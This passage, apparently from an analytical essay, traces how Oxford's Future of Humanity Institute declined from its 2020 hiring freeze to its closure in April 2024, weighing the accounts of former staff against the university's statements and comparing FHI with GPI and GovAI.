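The reported breaches are minor. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty paid the monthly charges. FHI staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of Outlook. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that in the early 2010s they also skipped procedures and left the head of administration to deal with the results.

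To the Faculty, these lapses could have added up to a real problem. Its officials may have worried about who would be held responsible if something went wrong on a trip without a risk assessment. Each lapse also took up an administrator's time, when the Faculty already had limited capacity to handle FHI's hiring. Some people at Oxford apparently thought that FHI's managers considered themselves above the rules. When the managers wanted more freedom, they asked their largest donor to approach the vice-chancellor. A Faculty official could reasonably have concluded that FHI should stop growing until it had fixed its administration.

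Even so, the breaches seem too small to explain how badly the conflict ended. None of them involves fraud, research misconduct or a large sum of money. The Faculty may have had more serious complaints that never became public, or it may have been as hostile as Flynn believes. Former FHI staff can't settle this on their own, because they know only what the Faculty chose to tell them.

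## From the freeze to the closure, and the points in dispute

### The freeze and the loss of staff, 2020–2022

FHI lost the ability to hire in late 2020. Ough writes that this shocked its staff and that there were several other new restrictions, including a freeze on fundraising. He attributes the hiring freeze to the university, while the closing statement on FHI's website attributes both freezes to the Faculty. If the university's leaders had already approved the freezes, FHI had little to gain by appealing to them against the Faculty.

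The effects came quickly. A former employee who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as jtm got a job offer from FHI in late 2020. In January 2021 the Research Scholars Programme tried and failed to recruit a new group of scholars. Open Philanthropy recommended another large grant for the programme that April, but it still had no new scholars when jtm's post was written. It is unclear whether Oxford ever accepted the money.

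Much of the 2018 award also remained unspent, though Sandberg doesn't give a figure. Some of it may never have reached Oxford, because more than half of the award depended on hiring. The freeze therefore stopped FHI from spending money it already had and probably from qualifying for more.

Ough doesn't say when FHI appealed to the vice-chancellor through Open Philanthropy, but the order of his account suggests it did so before Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021.

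GovAI left the university the same year. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's "bureaucratic restrictions". The anonymous forum writer who criticised Bostrom in 2023 thought the freeze was only part of the reason. GovAI was FHI's largest team, so its departure probably explains much of the fall in staff numbers.

By the time Singh left in June 2022, FHI was back to its 2017 headcount. Ough doesn't give the number, but it was probably well below the peak of around 40. The Faculty sent a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of Singh's hours. Singh described FHI's decline to Ough as "death by a thousand paper cuts".

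Sandberg blames the freeze for the loss of lead researchers and most of the promising junior staff. Because contracts lasted two or three years, a hiring freeze would have shrunk FHI quickly even if everyone had been happy. But jtm, who was not happy, went part-time after a few months and later resigned, partly because of a lack of management, support and strategy at FHI.

In the summer of 2022, some staff hoped the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried would become a new donor. He was planning large gifts to work on the long-term future, but his business collapsed that autumn and turned out to be a fraud. His money would probably have done little for FHI anyway, because it already had funds it couldn't use.

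### Bostrom's suspension, 2023

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email to a mailing list, after learning that a critic was about to make the email public. It contained a racist claim about intelligence and a racial slur. Oxford suspended him while the university and the Faculty investigated. In August 2023 a university representative told him, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere. He then returned to his duties.

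During the suspension, FHI had nobody who could speak for it. Oxford had forbidden Bostrom to contact his colleagues or do any FHI work, and a former colleague described him to Ough as "an extreme stickler for rules". The remaining staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute. According to Ough's sources, the university refused to discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director.

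A recognised deputy might have been able to insist on a meeting. But Bowerman, the last person any source calls assistant director, had left in 2017, and the administrator who replaced Singh was on loan from the Faculty. One forum commenter suggested Sandberg or the philosopher Toby Ord, another long-serving researcher, as interim director, but no source mentions such an appointment.

### The rescue plans

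Senior staff discussed several ways of saving FHI during its last years. Ough doesn't date them, and he explains the failure of only two.

The least drastic plan was to hire a chief executive and leave Bostrom in charge of research. It is unclear why this did not happen. Bostrom would have had to give up some of his authority, and an outside candidate would have needed an exemption from the freeze. Either obstacle could have stopped the plan.

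Staff also considered moving FHI into one of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing, but no college is known to have agreed or received a formal proposal. A transfer to the Faculty of Physics got as far as discussions with that faculty. FHI staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the move, but Ough reports only their suspicion. The Faculty of Physics may have had its own doubts about taking on a troubled institute whose research was mostly not physics.

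Leaving Oxford altogether was the most practical option, since GovAI had already done it, but FHI's staff valued their connection with the university and were reluctant to give it up.

### The closure and Oxford's reasons

In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Sandberg says the Faculty announced this decision, but communication was poor to the end. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI since 2019, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April. Bostrom told Ough he felt relieved, because he had expected the Faculty to "let us bleed out".

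The university's public statement was vague. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times (2024) that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI "after such consideration". The spokesperson praised FHI's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue its work. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the same statement.

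The more specific reason comes from Bostrom, who told Ough that the university said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Ough notes that Oxford hasn't contradicted this, though that is weaker than confirmation.

The explanation is plausible, but later events cast some doubt on it. Ough reports in his book that within four months Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab, which would belong to the Faculty of Philosophy and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough assumes that Oxford meant it to replace FHI. The closure may have freed the administrators' time, or the new lab may have needed much less of it. Still, the Faculty evidently had room for an institute on a similar subject with different people.

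### The cause of the freeze

Every former member of FHI who spoke to Ough believed that the freeze and the measures around it were meant to throttle their work. They could also have been a response to FHI's conduct, or a sign that the Faculty's administrators couldn't cope.

The anonymous forum writer of 2023 blamed FHI's conduct, saying that the Faculty had stopped it from hiring until it solved its administrative problems. The writer cites no document for this, but there is good evidence that the restriction applied to FHI in particular. When another commenter suggested that Oxford had paused all hiring because of the pandemic, jtm replied that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had kept recruiting long after FHI had to stop. GPI belonged to the same Faculty and used the same offices. The resignation letter of August 2021, which jtm quotes, gives the cause as an "unreasonably bad relationship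 with the faculty", a phrase that doesn't establish who was at fault.

Support from FHI's side strengthens the case that the Faculty had limited capacity. Sandberg, who is very critical of the Faculty's bureaucracy, accepts that it had limited administrative capacity for hiring and says that this held back spending from the 2018 award even before the freeze. Ough's claim that FHI had outgrown the Faculty would also support the case, but it is doubtful. In the University of Oxford's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, a submission to a national assessment of research, the Faculty counted more than 150 professional philosophers, almost four times FHI's staff at its peak. Ough may have been comparing something else, such as research budgets. The number of Faculty administrators would be a better measure of the strain, but it is unknown.

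Most likely FHI needed more help than the Faculty could easily give, and after years of friction the Faculty was no longer willing to try. GPI could still hire, so capacity doesn't explain everything, but the money was already going unspent before the freeze, which conduct alone doesn't explain.

The best evidence would be the Faculty's formal review of FHI in early 2022, but jtm never heard the outcome. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, another commenter recalls being consulted for a review of FHI's position in Oxford and "various options". If this was the same review, it dealt with FHI's future as well as its paperwork. The original notice of the freeze would also help, since it should show whether the Faculty set conditions for lifting it.

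### The chances of repair after 2020

Ó hÉigeartaigh had improved relations in 2011 with little more than monthly meetings, which raises the question of whether someone like him could have done it again. The Faculty sometimes agreed to negotiated exceptions to the freeze, so some of its officials were still willing to deal with FHI. In 2023 several forum commenters thought that a new director, or a strong co-director, might get hiring restored. One found it hard to believe that the Faculty would hold a grudge against new leaders.

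On the other hand, no one had a better record with the Faculty than Ó hÉigeartaigh, and he was still working with Oxford on possible solutions in 2022, without success. He doubted that his old methods would still have worked.

His failure is not a complete test, though, because he had left FHI seven years earlier and was working in Cambridge. He could give advice and talk to people he knew, but he couldn't promise that FHI would follow the Faculty's procedures, and he no longer held a post that let him refuse Bostrom. Singh was at FHI and worked extremely hard, but there is no evidence that she had that authority either.

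After 2020, a well-connected manager would probably have needed control over FHI's dealings with the Faculty, and the Faculty's trust that Bostrom would respect that control. Bostrom could have granted the control, but only the Faculty's officials know whether they would have trusted him to respect it. If the records show that FHI got more of the exceptions when a particular person negotiated, that would suggest that the choice of manager still mattered.

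### The effect of the email

The email can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. Relations were also very bad by the time it came to light. The commenter who took part in the earlier review called them "highly dysfunctional". Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The investigation had also ended in his favour.

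Bostrom is the only public source for that denial, and Oxford had a reason to give it whether or not it was true. Having cleared him, the university could hardly say that it was closing his institute over the same matter. The Faculty decided not to renew the contracts within months of his return. That timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish one, because the suspension may only have delayed a decision that the Faculty already wanted to make.

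The email did other damage. It left FHI without a working director for much of 2023, just when it needed one to argue for its survival. At least one researcher, Jonas Sandbrink, who worked on biosecurity, resigned over it and criticised Bostrom's attitude to social justice as he left. An FHI alumnus told Ough that the controversy had further harmed the institute's reputation. Any college or faculty thinking of taking FHI in would have had to consider how the controversy looked.

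So the email probably made a rescue less likely without being the reason FHI needed one. The dates of the talks with Physics would help to test this. If the talks failed before January 2023, the email had less to do with FHI's end than if they failed afterwards. The documents behind the decision on contracts would be more direct evidence.

### Whether such an institute could last in the Faculty

The obvious comparisons are GPI, which stayed inside the Faculty, and GovAI, which left. They give some idea of what FHI might have gained or lost by staying or leaving.

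GPI did several things that FHI did not. Its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed philosophy and economics journals, and graduates of its economics programme went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. GPI also changed leaders; in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, the economist Vivalt describes taking over from its founding director, Hilary Greaves.

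GPI also had administrative help from outside. Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 for GPI's operating costs through a charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. Two later grants, worth £2,395,000 in total, went through both the charity and the university, according to Open Philanthropy. jtm believed that most or all of GPI's staff were university employees, so the charity probably didn't replace the Faculty's hiring system, though it could have taken on some of the Faculty's work. GPI's hiring success is therefore weaker evidence that the Faculty could easily support such an institute, but it adds to the case that FHI should have found a similar arrangement.

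The Global Priorities Institute also closed, by its own account at the end of July 2025, seven years after it was founded. FHI lasted longer, surviving for about 15 years before the freeze began and more than three years afterwards.

GovAI has done better. Sandberg says that it had "great success" as an independent organisation, and in 2025 Ough described it as still helping to shape how society manages AI. Both were sympathetic observers, and GovAI had advantages that FHI might have lacked. It left with one subject, a single team and its own leader, at a time when interest in AI policy was growing fast. FHI would have had to move a much more varied group of researchers, some of whom worked on topics with few other funders. Even so, given GovAI's example, the reluctance of FHI's staff to leave Oxford looks like a serious mistake.

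Some of the same people have since made that choice. By 2025 Ord and Fin Moorhouse, another former FHI researcher, had joined Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford with no link to the university. William MacAskill, who had worked at GPI, was already there. Ough also reports that Ord worked on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School after FHI closed, so some research of this kind could still be done at the university, outside the Faculty.

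None of this proves that the Faculty was unable to house such an institute. Much depends on why GPI closed. If GPI faced restrictions like those on FHI, despite its conventional publications and better relations, the Faculty would bear much more of the blame for both closures. If GPI's funders or leaders decided to end it, its closure would have little bearing on FHI's.
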